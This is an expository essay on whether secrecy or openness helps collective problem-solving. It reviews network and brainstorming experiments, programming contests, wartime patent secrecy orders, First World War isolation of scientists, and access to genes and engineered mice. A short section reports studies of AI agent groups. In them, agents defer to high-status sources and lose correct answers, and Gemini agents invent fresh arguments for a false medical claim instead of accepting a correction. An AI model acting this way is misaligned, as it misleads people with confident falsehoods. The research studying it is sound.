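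*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, a study by Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic, shows that either kind of network can perform better on the same problem, depending on how members copy one another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members adopt the most common solution around them. People who wait for a solution to become common are slower to abandon their own than people who copy whoever is currently doing best.

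In the experiment with the most research-like task, groups with fewer links did better. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 data scientists to build statistical models, for example to predict a company's weekly sales. In each of eight trials, two groups started from identical positions on the same problem. One group was fully connected, while members of the other saw the work of only four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups. After 15 rounds, the less connected group had both the better average and the better best solution in all eight trials. Only less connected groups found the best possible model, which they did in four trials.

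Members of both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns on exploration. The less connected groups did better because their members explored from more varied starting points. But Brackbill and Centola had built Lazer and Friedman's assumptions into the software. Participants could add or remove only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made their model worse. By contrast, a data scientist at work can try a completely different model and stay with it for a week while it still performs badly.

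Whether contact does harm therefore seems to depend on how easily a latecomer can test an alternative. A field that has converged too early can recover if someone can show within a few days that a new approach works. Early contact is more dangerous when a new approach needs years of groundwork before it can compete with the leading one, because people will probably give up on it too soon.

Some experts may do best if they work alone until it is time to compare answers. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (2020) compares people who each build on the previous person's answer with people who work alone and then pick the best answer among them. Building on earlier answers worked better than working alone on smooth problems but worse on rugged ones. Independent solvers also did better when each person could change many features of a solution at once, which the paper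 likens to a group of experts.

### Brainstorming alone and together

People can ask colleagues for suggestions as well as copy their finished solutions. In simulations by Akçakır and colleagues, a fully connected group did better than a group connected in a line when searchers asked each other for suggestions, but worse when they copied each other. Brainstorming groups also exchange suggestions, so one might expect them to benefit from contact.

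Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block asked people to brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then combined the lists of people who had worked alone in sets of four, counting repeated ideas once, and found nearly twice as many ideas as the groups had produced. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 experiments of this kind. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used pairs. Results for the number of good or original ideas were less consistent, although a later review, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, concludes that groups produce fewer good ideas as well.

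Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. People in groups might fear criticism, leave the work to others, or lose ideas while they wait to speak.

Fear of criticism matters most to the argument for secrecy, because closed settings are supposed to protect people from ridicule. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one, people who were told that everyone else in their group had brainstormed before offered fewer ideas and felt more inhibited, though they may also have thought that the experts didn't need their help. In another, people working alone produced about as many ideas when they believed that three judges were rating them from behind a one-way mirror. Diehl and Stroebe found that worry about being judged did reduce the output of people working alone, but did not seem to be the main reason groups did worse.

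Leaving the work to others wasn't the main reason groups did worse either. In an experiment with 48 schoolboys, participants produced more ideas when they expected the researchers to assess them individually, but groups still did much worse than individuals.

Most of the loss came from production blocking, which means people can't speak while somebody else is talking. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* describes the key comparison, in which groups whose members could speak at any time produced as many ideas as people working alone. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx suggested that waiting to express an idea disrupts the search for more, and tested this by imposing delays on individuals at computers. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), which reviews three decades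 of this research, confirms that blocking interferes with thinking. It also reports evidence that other people's ideas can be stimulating, so sharing might help once nobody has to wait.

These experiments support letting people write down their ideas before a meeting, but they are a poor reason to withhold results. Scientists can read a rival's paper without having to pause their own thinking while someone else talks. Blocking also affects secret meetings as much as public ones, if people take turns to speak. The same review found that people who choose among their own ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones, so variety can still be lost after the ideas are written down.

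### Groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on groups of AI agents, meaning programs that use language models and exchange messages with each other. These groups cost little to rerun, and researchers can start each version of an experiment from the same initial answers.

In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) varied who could receive messages from whom and each agent's status in the group. The agents answered mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, first alone and then over several rounds of discussion. Discussion improved accuracy most when the most influential agents were also the most competent. When less competent agents had the influence, accuracy fell over repeated rounds, and groups could lose correct answers some members had started with. Agents gave the same evidence more weight when it came from a high-status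 source, especially if the evidence was weak or wrong. Das and Roy recovered much of the lost accuracy by making agents less willing to change their minds when the evidence conflicted with the source's influence. Like the random jumps made by the simulated searchers, this remedy didn't require anyone to stop communicating.

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) kept the communication pattern the same and varied disagreement. Groups of five AI agents discussed a false claim, such as that lemons cure cancer, and then received a correction. In some groups, whenever the answers became too similar, a prompt told each agent to find a different flaw in the consensus. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of groups that accepted the correction by 17.7 percentage points, whereas giving agents permanently different personalities lowered it by 8.1 points. With Gemini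 2.5 Flash, the prompt made the answers more varied but didn't help. In 94% of a sample of replies to the prompt, the Gemini agents invented new arguments for the same false claim. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that counting different answers can overstate exploration, since a group can produce many arguments without considering a second conclusion.

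Neither experiment tests discovery directly. The questions had known answers, and the agents in Arman's experiment only had to accept a correction that somebody else supplied.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The experiments with human groups were short. A trial in the route experiment lasted at most about 14 minutes, and the breaks between contact lasted less than two minutes. Derex and Boyd's game took a little over half an hour. A research group isolated for several years would face problems that these volunteers didn't. Derex and Boyd note that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory are more likely to lose skills and knowledge, whereas their players could look up how to make any ingredient they had found.

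In the route, remedy and statistics experiments, participants also received an accurate score within seconds. They couldn't mistake a bad solution for a good one, so they didn't need outside critics. The experiments therefore leave out one of the main benefits of openness, as well as the problem in Zollman's model, where an unlucky result makes everyone abandon a good method.

Participants also had no reason to hide anything. Bernstein and colleagues paid people 50 cents for each round in which they found the shortest route, regardless of what others in their group found. Nobody could lose credit to a rival or give up because someone else was ahead. Boudreau and Lakhani's bioinformatics contest is closer to research in this respect, because its participants competed for prizes.

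Finally, these experiments vary isolation more than secrecy. When two people in the route experiment had contact, each saw the other's work, so the results can't separate the effect of not seeing other people's work from the effect of not sharing one's own. A secretive laboratory that keeps up with its field is closer to the constant-contact condition than to the no-contact condition.

Even regular publication differs from the intermittent contact that worked well in the route experiment. People in that experiment saw all their colleagues' latest routes, including the bad ones, and the leaders learned from routes worse than their own. Scientists who publish only their successes withhold their worse results.

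## Programming contests run under open and closed rules

Unlike the laboratory experiments, online programming contests have rivals, prizes and problems that take days of work. The organisers also control what each entrant can see, so they can hide or reveal everyone's code while keeping the problem the same.

### A genomics contest with three sets of rules

Boudreau and Lakhani ran their contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for cash. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that identifies the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. Programs scored points for accuracy and speed. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the 733 people who signed up by their past results on the site, then took them three at a time in rank order and randomly assigned one to each of three groups. The groups had about 244 people each and were nearly equal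 in skill.

In the closed group, entrants could see everyone's scores and rankings throughout the two weeks, but nobody else's code. In the open group, every program appeared on the site as soon as its author submitted it, and anyone could copy it. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second. All the first week's programs became visible at the switch.

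| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Top score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The closed group searched more widely, but its best result was worse than the open group's. Only the open group's stronger members had an advantage. The group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's, but its top tenth scored at least 94, compared with at least 47 for the closed group's top tenth.

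According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers experiment with open innovation*, the best entries were also faster and more accurate than a benchmark program from the US National Institutes of Health, although the programmers had no known experience in biology.

*Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, calls the closed rule "closed secrecy", but the rule hid only methods. Entrants always knew how good the leading program was, whereas they would not normally know how well a rival's secret project was doing.

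### Effort and reuse

Boudreau and Lakhani had predicted that open rules would allow more reuse but weaken incentives, because credit for unfinished work is hard to secure. Others can cite or license a finished paper or patent, but someone who wrote a half-working program has more trouble proving how much a later success owes to it.

People put in less effort under the open rule. Only 14% of the open group submitted anything, compared with 19% of the closed group, and those who submitted averaged three programs each, rather than seven. They also reported working 10 hours rather than 14, though only 60% of entrants answered that survey. Competition was not the cause, because the open group had fewer active rivals, and extra rivals reduce everyone's incentive to try. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) found this effect in data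 from 9,661 software contests.

People in the open group made heavy use of each other's work. Of the 33 active people, 30 looked at other people's programs, opening 34 each on average, mostly in the first week. Another 46 people looked at programs but never submitted one. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that some of them may have decided not to enter after seeing what others had done, much as Elton leaves the race in Bergstrom and colleagues' model.

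The evidence on incentives is weaker than the evidence on reuse, because the groups also had different prizes. In a 2014 review for the legal website Jotwell, Chris Buccafusco pointed out that winners in the open group received less. The top prize each week was $500 in the closed group but $250 in the open group, where half the money went to people whose code the winners said they had used. The smaller prize may therefore explain some of the drop in effort. Buccafusco added that open rules can encourage weaker programmers to take part, because they can copy a high-scoring program near the end.

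### Signs of convergence

Three experts read all 654 programs and recorded which of ten techniques each used. One technique compared short chunks of the sequences to rule out poor matches, and another processed up to 16 characters at once. Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination of techniques as a separate approach.

The closed group tried 27 approaches and the open group tried 19, but the closed group also submitted more than three times as many programs. The higher total is therefore not strong evidence of bolder exploration, and per program the open group tried more than twice as many approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort in the open group probably explains part of the difference in variety.

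The spread of programs across approaches is better evidence. Two programs picked at random from the open group used the same approach about 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the closed group. Individuals in the open group also tried slightly fewer approaches, 1.67 on average compared with 1.96. Most scores in the open group rose together, close behind the leader's, while those in the closed group rose and fell independently.

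The open group also seems to have converged on good approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked each approach by the best score anyone achieved with it, and every program in the open group used one from the top half. This evidence is partly circular, though, because an approach that many people refine will reach a higher score than an equally promising one that a single person tries once.

### One group for each rule

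Boudreau and Lakhani wanted to see how a whole population responds to a rule, including people who choose not to take part. That required large groups, so they could test each rule on only one group. The top score is the result most exposed to luck, because one exceptional programmer in the open group could have raised it and others could then have copied her work. The mixed group's results make luck a somewhat less likely explanation, since they fell between those of the other two groups on participation, submissions, approaches and top score.

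They also warn against generalising from the open group's better result. They expect the same trade-offs elsewhere, but whether open or closed rules work better will depend on the problem and on how people are rewarded.

Repeating this kind of contest has become much easier. MathWorks' *Agent vs. Agent* describes how its author built an open programming contest between AI agents in a few hours. Researchers could run hundreds of these with the code hidden and hundreds with it visible to test the effect of copying, but this wouldn't show whether people lose interest when rivals can take their work.

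Of the three groups, the mixed group came closest to the approach the models support, which is to work apart for a while and then share. Its median score was about twice that of either other group, but its top score was lower than the open group's. Its members had only one week to combine their findings, so a longer contest might have ended differently.

### Counting records

For *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million attempts in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures and Formula 1 racing, and noted each new record. In every field, records came in bursts separated by long periods without any.

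Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution consists of many components. Each component has a score between 0 and 1, and the quality of the solution is a weighted sum of these scores. A new attempt takes one of two forms:

- A radical reset starts again, drawing a new random score for every component.
- An incremental refinement keeps the best solution so far and draws a new score for one component. Refinements continue on that component until one succeeds, then move to the next.

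If people made only radical resets, records would soon become rare. The hundredth attempt would be no more likely than any of the previous 99 to be the best so far, so it would have a 1% chance of setting a record. The chances for each attempt, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/100, add up to about five records in the first hundred. Refinements keep records coming because each success moves the search to another component, which may be easier to improve. The model implies that going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 produces about seven and a half times as many records when people make refinements, but only a third more when they just make resets.

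In this model, secrecy prevents others from refining the leader's solution. They must instead improve their own inferior solutions or find something better from scratch. Yin and Wang therefore predict more records under open rules.

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examines 19 week-long contests run by MathWorks, the company behind the programming language MATLAB. The problems, such as planning the shortest trip through a long list of cities, were too hard for anyone to solve perfectly in a week. In the first six contests, all code was visible from the start. From 2004, the organisers hid all code and scores on the first day, which they called "darkness". On the second day, "twilight", entrants could see how they ranked but not each other's code. From the third day onwards, "daylight", everything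 was visible.

Yin and Wang compared the closed days with the same period in the earlier contests and with the open days of the same contests. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length.

Neither comparison is perfect. The earlier contests had different problems and entrants, and within a contest the closed phase always came first. The first-day rules hid entrants' own scores as well as other people's work, so entrants couldn't use their scores to check whether a change had helped. This missing feedback may explain some of the difference. The closed days also weren't completely closed, since entrants in one contest exchanged ideas about strategy in its online discussion on the first day (Poh, 2005, *MATLAB Programming Contest*).

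### What a record is worth

A very small change can set a new record. Ned Gulley, who helped to run the contests, gives an example in *In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2016), a reissued article. Suppose the leading program lists the numbers from 1 to 10 one by one. Anyone who knows a faster way to write the list can copy the program, change that line and take first place. Gulley calls this a tweak, and a completely new approach a leap.

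Miu and colleagues found that tweaks took the lead 16 times as often as leaps, but a leap that took the lead improved the score about 11 times as much on average as a tweak that did. Leaps therefore made up only one in 17 of the entries that took the lead, but produced around 40% of the progress.

Counting records gives a tweak and a leap the same weight, so it favours open rules, which make tweaking easy. In an invented example, a closed phase has 5 leaps and 12 tweaks, and an open phase has 1 leap and 38 tweaks. The open phase has 2.3 times as many records, but if a tweak is worth 1 point and a leap 11, the closed phase has made more progress, by 67 points to 49. Yin and Wang's comparison doesn't show how many leaps each phase produced.

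There is better evidence that openness sped up progress as well as record-setting. In *Rivalry and the Rules in Collective Problem‐Solving*, the economist Paul David studied seven of the MathWorks contests held between 2004 and 2007 and found that solutions improved faster in the open phase.

David also found that people submitted programs more often in the open phase, the opposite of what happened on TopCoder. One likely reason is that the MathWorks prizes were items such as T-shirts and caps, so entrants had no prize money to lose when others copied them. Gulley reports that people complained about having their entries tweaked but worked hard to regain the lead. The trade-off between incentives and reuse may be weaker where people compete mainly for reputation and the site records who contributed what. Timing could also explain some of the increase, because the open phase included the rush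 before the deadline.

The open phases narrowed the search. Half of all entries were almost identical to the leading program, and the variety of code fell as each contest went on. Miu and colleagues warn that entrants may settle on an inferior solution because they neglect new ideas that don't take the lead immediately. The closed phase seems to have protected some variety. When the code became visible in the 2005 contest, one entrant looked at three of the top programs, including his own, and wrote that "they each look different in style".

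### The leader's advantage

In a closed contest, only the record holder can refine the best solution. Yin and Wang's model predicts that between the hundredth and ten-thousandth attempts, the leader's chance of setting another record with each attempt will fall by about half, while everyone else's will fall to about a hundredth of what it was. They found a similar pattern in closed data-science contests. Record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while other people's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made.

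So closed rules mainly benefit whoever is already ahead, even when they slow the field. Skill may explain part of the gap, since record holders are presumably better than average and Yin and Wang did not assign the lead at random. They suggest that frontier AI developers who keep their best models private may have the same advantage, but did not test this.

If sharing is voluntary, the leaders have little reason to do it. Tausczik and Wang (2017), in *To Share, or Not to Share?*, studied 25 contests on Kaggle, a data-science site where entrants may publish their code during a contest. Only 10% of entrants shared code, and those in the middle of the rankings were the most likely to do so. Sharing was associated with better results for individuals but not for the contest as a whole. This fits Bergstrom and colleagues' prediction that strong competitors will hold back partial results. The gains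 from compulsory sharing on TopCoder may therefore not appear where people can choose what to reveal.

### Why closure hurt the best result here

In Bernstein and colleagues' route-finding experiment, groups' best routes were better when members never saw each other's work than when they were in constant contact. In the genomics contest, by contrast, the closed group's best program was much worse than the open group's. Chance may partly explain the different results, since the contest had only one group under each rule, but the tasks also differed in important ways.

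One person could find the shortest route through 25 cities alone, and then there was nothing left to improve. The genomics program had many parts that different people could improve separately. Someone who knew how to make a program run faster could speed up somebody else's more accurate method without losing the accuracy. In the MathWorks contests, successful entries contained code from 19 people on average. In a closed contest, each person has to work out every part alone, so even someone with the best approach may finish with a mediocre program.

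Copying also did more harm in the route experiment. A nearly shortest route may share few turns with the shortest one, so a group that gathers around it can get stuck. The open genomics group gathered around approaches that could still be improved a lot. If the early leader's approach had allowed little further improvement, the same copying could have left the open group worse off than the closed one.

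Scientists had worked on this kind of sequence comparison since the early days of gene sequencing, and the entrants could draw on methods that were known to work. The contest therefore tested how well people improve and combine existing methods more than how they find a first one. Innovation Growth Lab advises using final disclosure where no workable solution exists. This is a reasonable inference from the closed group's wider search, but none of the three groups faced such a problem.

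## Natural experiments in which research was sealed off or opened up

Programming contests last a week or two, and few careers depend on them. Wars and changes in the law have cut off or opened up real research for years at a time, and economists have used several of these events as natural experiments. But nobody assigned secrecy at random, so each study depends on finding a fair comparison.

### Inventions that officials made secret

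In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to keep an invention secret, and to withhold the patent, for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Anyone who received a secrecy order could not tell outsiders about the invention. From 1941 the penalty for breaking an order was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors couldn't appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment if they eventually received a patent.

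In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the effects of patent secrecy orders during the Second World War. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of them, about one for every 25 applications. At the height of the programme, officials ordered secrecy for more than half of all applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

Officials deliberately chose important inventions to keep secret, and these would have attracted more citations anyway. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would therefore overstate any benefit of secrecy. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as typical patents from the same field and year.

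Gross got round this problem by using the fact that the government cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, on 30 November 1945. An invention submitted in 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years, but one submitted in 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with patents from the same field and year that officials had reviewed but left open, then checked whether the gap between the two groups changed from 1940 to 1945. If the inventions officials chose to keep secret were better than the others by the same amount every year, that advantage cancels out and the change reflects the length of secrecy. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

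The effect appeared among patent holders who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran most wartime research.

| Year of application | Extra years until the patent was granted, all secret patents | Chance of ever being cited, compared with reviewed but open patents (holders without contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | 6.5 points lower |
| 1941 | 2.3 | 3.9 points lower |
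| 1942 | 1.3 | 1.7 points lower |
| 1943 | 0.8 | 2.1 points higher |
| 1944 | 0.4 | 0.4 points higher |
| 1945 | 0.2 | 6.4 points higher |

From 1940 to 1945 the gap moved by 12.9 percentage points in favour of the secret patents. About 86% of all patents in this group received at least one citation by 1979, so this is a difference of roughly 15%. Only 1943 and 1945 differ clearly from 1940. Secret patents from 1945 also received about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940.

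Patent examiners probably added most of these citations, so a citation shows that someone later invented something related, but not necessarily that the inventor had read the earlier patent. Citations are still a reasonable measure of follow-on work.

Gross found no effect of secrecy orders among holders with war-research contracts, and no clear effect across all holders combined. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with suppliers and other trusted firms, so more people may have been able to build on it. The harm from a secrecy order may therefore depend on how many people know about the invention.

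The weakest assumption is that officials' standards stayed the same. If officials became choosier, the later secret patents would have been better inventions, and their extra citations would have had nothing to do with shorter secrecy. Gross found no sign of this in the administrators' papers or in features that usually predict citations, such as a patent's length. Officials made about 25% of the applications they reviewed secret in 1941 and 40% in 1945, which suggests that standards may even have loosened. Holders' citations of their own earlier patents also showed no effect, as one would expect if secrecy was the cause, because a firm always knows about its own secret inventions. Better inventions would probably have attracted more citations from their owners too.

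Gross also traced words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. New words from secret patents spread less than other new words if the patents were filed in 1940, but not if they were filed in 1943 or 1944. This comparison doesn't depend on examiners' citations, but fewer than 100 of the words came from secret patents.

The inventions seem to have been delayed rather than forgotten. Patents with short secrecy terms were cited more than those with longer terms by inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference faded among inventions filed after that. Gross describes a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

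### What the orders did to the inventors' own plans

A secrecy order also prevented its recipient from selling or licensing an invention if doing so would reveal it. To see whether products were held back, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

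This evidence comes from one company, though it was the largest US chemical manufacturer and had received the most secrecy orders. The catalogues also don't show whether customers bought something similar from another supplier.

The effect on firms' choice of field lasted longer. For each patent holder and field, Gross calculated what share of the holder's wartime applications officials had made secret, then compared the holder's patenting in that field before and after the war. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of filing at least one patent in the field if that share rose from 0% to 100%.

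| Patent holders | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
| Without war-research contracts | −40 points | −38 points | −26 points |
| With fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 points | −65 points | −40 points |

Holders with contracts or many earlier patents showed no clear change. A large company could move its staff to another project or sell to the government, while a small firm with one promising field had fewer choices. Some firms stopped patenting altogether.

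These figures may overstate the loss of research, because a firm that stopped applying for patents may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, since large firms are usually the ones that switch between patents and trade secrets, and they changed least. Alternatively, the most heavily affected firms may have moved further into military work and left when wartime demand collapsed. The lack of an effect among government contractors is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

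The results also don't show that whole technologies slowed down. The fields with the highest rates of secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross had no comparable fields without secrecy, so he couldn't tell whether these fields would have grown faster with less secrecy.

The orders kept the inventions hidden. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books from 1945, when most of the orders ended, with no such difference beforehand. If many outsiders had independently made and described the same inventions, the words would probably have spread earlier.

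### A later generation of secret patents

Congress made the wartime powers permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Secrecy orders under the Act last a year, but officials can renew them and inventors can appeal. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been secret under the Act. It used them to compare secrecy with disclosure, whereas Gross had compared longer and shorter periods of secrecy.

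To estimate what outsiders missed when a patent was kept secret, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri counted citations to the older patents it built on, since nobody could cite the secret patent itself. Suppose an engineer patents an antenna and a second engineer improves it. If the improvement is public, other people may build on it and cite the original antenna patent too. Those later inventions may never appear if officials make the improvement secret, and the original patent will then receive fewer citations.

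The economists matched each older patent that a secret invention had built on with others whose next improvement had stayed public. The matched patents came from the same field and year and had received exactly as many citations up to the date of the secrecy order. The main comparison used orders that lasted more than three years, with 505 patents in the secret group and 1,244 in the open group. Both groups averaged 2.81 citations before the orders. During the secrecy period, the secret group received another 2.33 citations on average and the open group another 3.72.

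After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated that secrecy reduced citations by 1.35, about 41% of the average. Using a statistical method designed for counts, they estimated a 29% reduction. They also compared patent texts and found fewer patents that closely resembled the older ones.

The gap kept widening after the secret patents came out, even though everyone could now read the missing improvement. Five years later, the secret group was 2.48 citations behind. This is what the economists mean by a "lost generation" of inventions. Their result is consistent with Gross's finding that the disadvantage eventually faded, because they stopped counting citations after five years.

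Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year made no measurable difference. At the time, the Patent Office published nothing until it granted a patent, which typically took about two years, so outsiders could not have read about these inventions any sooner without the orders. This supports the comparison, because if the effect of longer orders came from the kind of inventions officials chose, short orders should have shown it too. It also suggests that secrecy does little harm if it ends before the work would normally have been published.

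Secrecy had no clear effect on citations from organisations within 100 kilometres of the older patent's owner, but it clearly reduced citations from those more than 500 kilometres away. This may be because engineers who live near each other can learn about a problem through shared employers, suppliers and acquaintances, while those farther away depend more on written sources.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups had equally good prospects. Two antennas with the same number of citations can still have different prospects if one is useful for missiles, and officials may have noticed that use before other inventors did. People in sensitive fields may also have avoided patents or received secrecy orders themselves, which would reduce citations without reducing invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore separately counted citations from organisations without defence contracts,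 and found an even larger loss among them. The wartime study also found that outsiders lost most.

Both studies concern secrecy imposed on inventors who had applied for patents, and so had planned to disclose their work in return for protection. A company that chooses secrecy usually expects to gain from it, and may have arranged its research accordingly. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also cite the economist Ivan Png, who found that secrecy can increase companies' spending on research, so the loss of follow-on inventions is only part of secrecy's effect.

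### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Patent applicants already have an invention, but the First World War interrupted science at an earlier stage, when researchers were still deciding what to study. The war also isolated scientists more than it made them secretive, because they mostly kept publishing but their papers stopped reaching the other side.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the date stamps that Harvard librarians put on new journals to measure how long World War I delayed the arrival of foreign research. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The British journal *Nature* was never more than a few weeks late. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914,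 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists excluded Germans and their former allies from most international meetings, and did not formally end the boycott until 1926.

Scientists soon knew much less about the other side's work. Allied and German-led scientists had cited each other's recent papers before the war, but the share of their citations going to recent enemy papers then fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. They went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, so hostility alone doesn't explain the drop. Scientists in neutral countries also continued to cite recent work from abroad.

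The two camps' research drifted apart, as the simulations of isolated groups would predict. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a program that recognises related terms, such as "manifold" and "topology". After 1914, papers' similarity to those from the enemy camp fell by about half a standard deviation relative to their similarity to papers from home. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons work, hardly changed the result. The camps therefore explored somewhat different topics, but the measure doesn't show whether each camp's research became more varied or converged on its own favourite topics.

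Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on enemy research to different degrees, to find out whether isolation harmed or helped the scientists themselves. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on German research, and 32% of their citations to the most important recent research went to the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups were in the same country during the same war, so differences in how their work changed after 1914 could reveal the effect of losing access to German research.

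Biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to biologists'. The estimates for all fields together imply the following losses for a field like American biochemistry, compared with one like American biology:

- Each scientist published about 0.15 fewer papers a year in leading journals.
- The chance of publishing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by about one in a thousand per year, which was roughly its entire pre-war level.
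- Scientists introduced fewer new terms into the titles of papers, a rough measure of new concepts. "Isotope" and "superconductor" are examples of such terms from this period.
- Fewer of their new terms later appeared in US patents.

These results count against the idea that isolation encourages bold research, because scientists who lost contact with the leaders produced fewer new concepts as well as fewer routine papers. Losing access to the most cited 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to a broader group of good papers, and the most productive scientists lost the most. Iaria and colleagues conclude that strong scientists make particular use of the best work by others.

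However, the study can't show whether science as a whole benefited from the split. It compares fields that depended on the enemy with fields that didn't, and removes any change that affected all of them in a given year. If separating the camps led to a discovery that helped everyone, the comparison would miss it. The models also predict that isolated groups benefit most after they reconnect, and the data end in 1930, only four years after the boycott did.

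The main assumption is that, without the loss of contact, fields that depended on enemy research would have developed like other fields. The war could have made this false in other ways, for instance if it drew in more students from the dependent fields or if professors in those fields did more military work. Iaria and colleagues allowed for differences between fields within each camp, for combat and for deaths. They also repeated the analysis without chemists, and the main result held. Before 1914 the dependent fields had been gaining on the others, so their later decline did not simply continue an old trend.

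The affected scientists' relative output had not recovered by 1930, even though by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war. Perhaps the scientists had lost skills and contacts that took longer to rebuild, but some other lasting effect of the war could also explain the lack of recovery.

### Opening access to genes and mice

If closing access reduces follow-on work, opening access should increase it. Two natural experiments in biology test this, though both involved restrictions on use as well as on information.

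In the late 1990s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were racing to read the human genome, the full set of human DNA. The public project's laboratories had agreed to put new sequence data online within 24 hours. Celera charged commercial users for its data and restricted how anyone could use or share them. The public project later sequenced the same genes, which made their sequences free to everyone, and it had done this for all of them by the end of 2003.

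The economist Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), compared genes that Celera sequenced first with those already in the public domain. She counted the later papers linking each gene to a disease or other trait and the diagnostic tests based on it. Celera's restrictions lasted at most about two years, but they reduced this work by about 20% to 30%, and the affected genes didn't fully catch up after the restrictions ended.

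Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with, perhaps because the public project had given priority to genes that doctors already cared about. Williams checked this by following the same genes as they moved into the public domain, which controls for permanent differences between them. Her estimate still assumes that nothing else changed interest in the genes at the same time. It also measures the harm from restricted access, not complete secrecy, since academics could consult Celera's data if they accepted the company's conditions.

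The restrictions on engineered mice mainly limited use of the animals rather than information about them, which scientists had already published. Du Pont controlled the rights to two important kinds. OncoMice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. Academic scientists who wanted to use or share the mice faced licensing terms and claims by Du Pont on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with Du Pont that made access much easier for academics.

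Fiona Murray and four co-authors studied these agreements in *Of Mice and Academics*, first circulated in 2009. They compared citations to the papers that introduced the affected mice with citations to papers about other engineered mice, before and after the change. Follow-on research on the affected mice increased significantly. Much of the increase came from scientists who had not used the mice before and from new lines of research.

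This is one of the few pieces of real-world evidence about the range of approaches, and it shows the opposite of the genomics contest, where open code narrowed the search. The difference is probably due to what people shared. Contestants who see the leading program have a reason to copy it, since they all want the same result. A mouse is a tool that a cancer specialist and a neurologist can use to study unrelated questions without adopting its inventor's approach.

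Murray and her colleagues also found that researchers did not develop fewer new engineered mice after the agreements. If tighter control had been an important reason to develop the animals, the number might have fallen. But most of their creators were academics, who could build a reputation from a widely used mouse, so the result may not apply to companies.

The comparison assumes that interest in the two groups of mice would otherwise have changed in the same way. But the National Institutes of Health presumably negotiated over one group because scientists particularly wanted those mice. If demand for them was about to rise anyway, the study overstates the effect of openness.

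### Publishing patent applications sooner

The strongest evidence on wasted duplication comes from a change in American patent law. Until late 2000, the Patent Office kept an application confidential until it granted the patent. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, it then began publishing most applications 18 months after filing. Outsiders could read about a typical invention roughly two years earlier.

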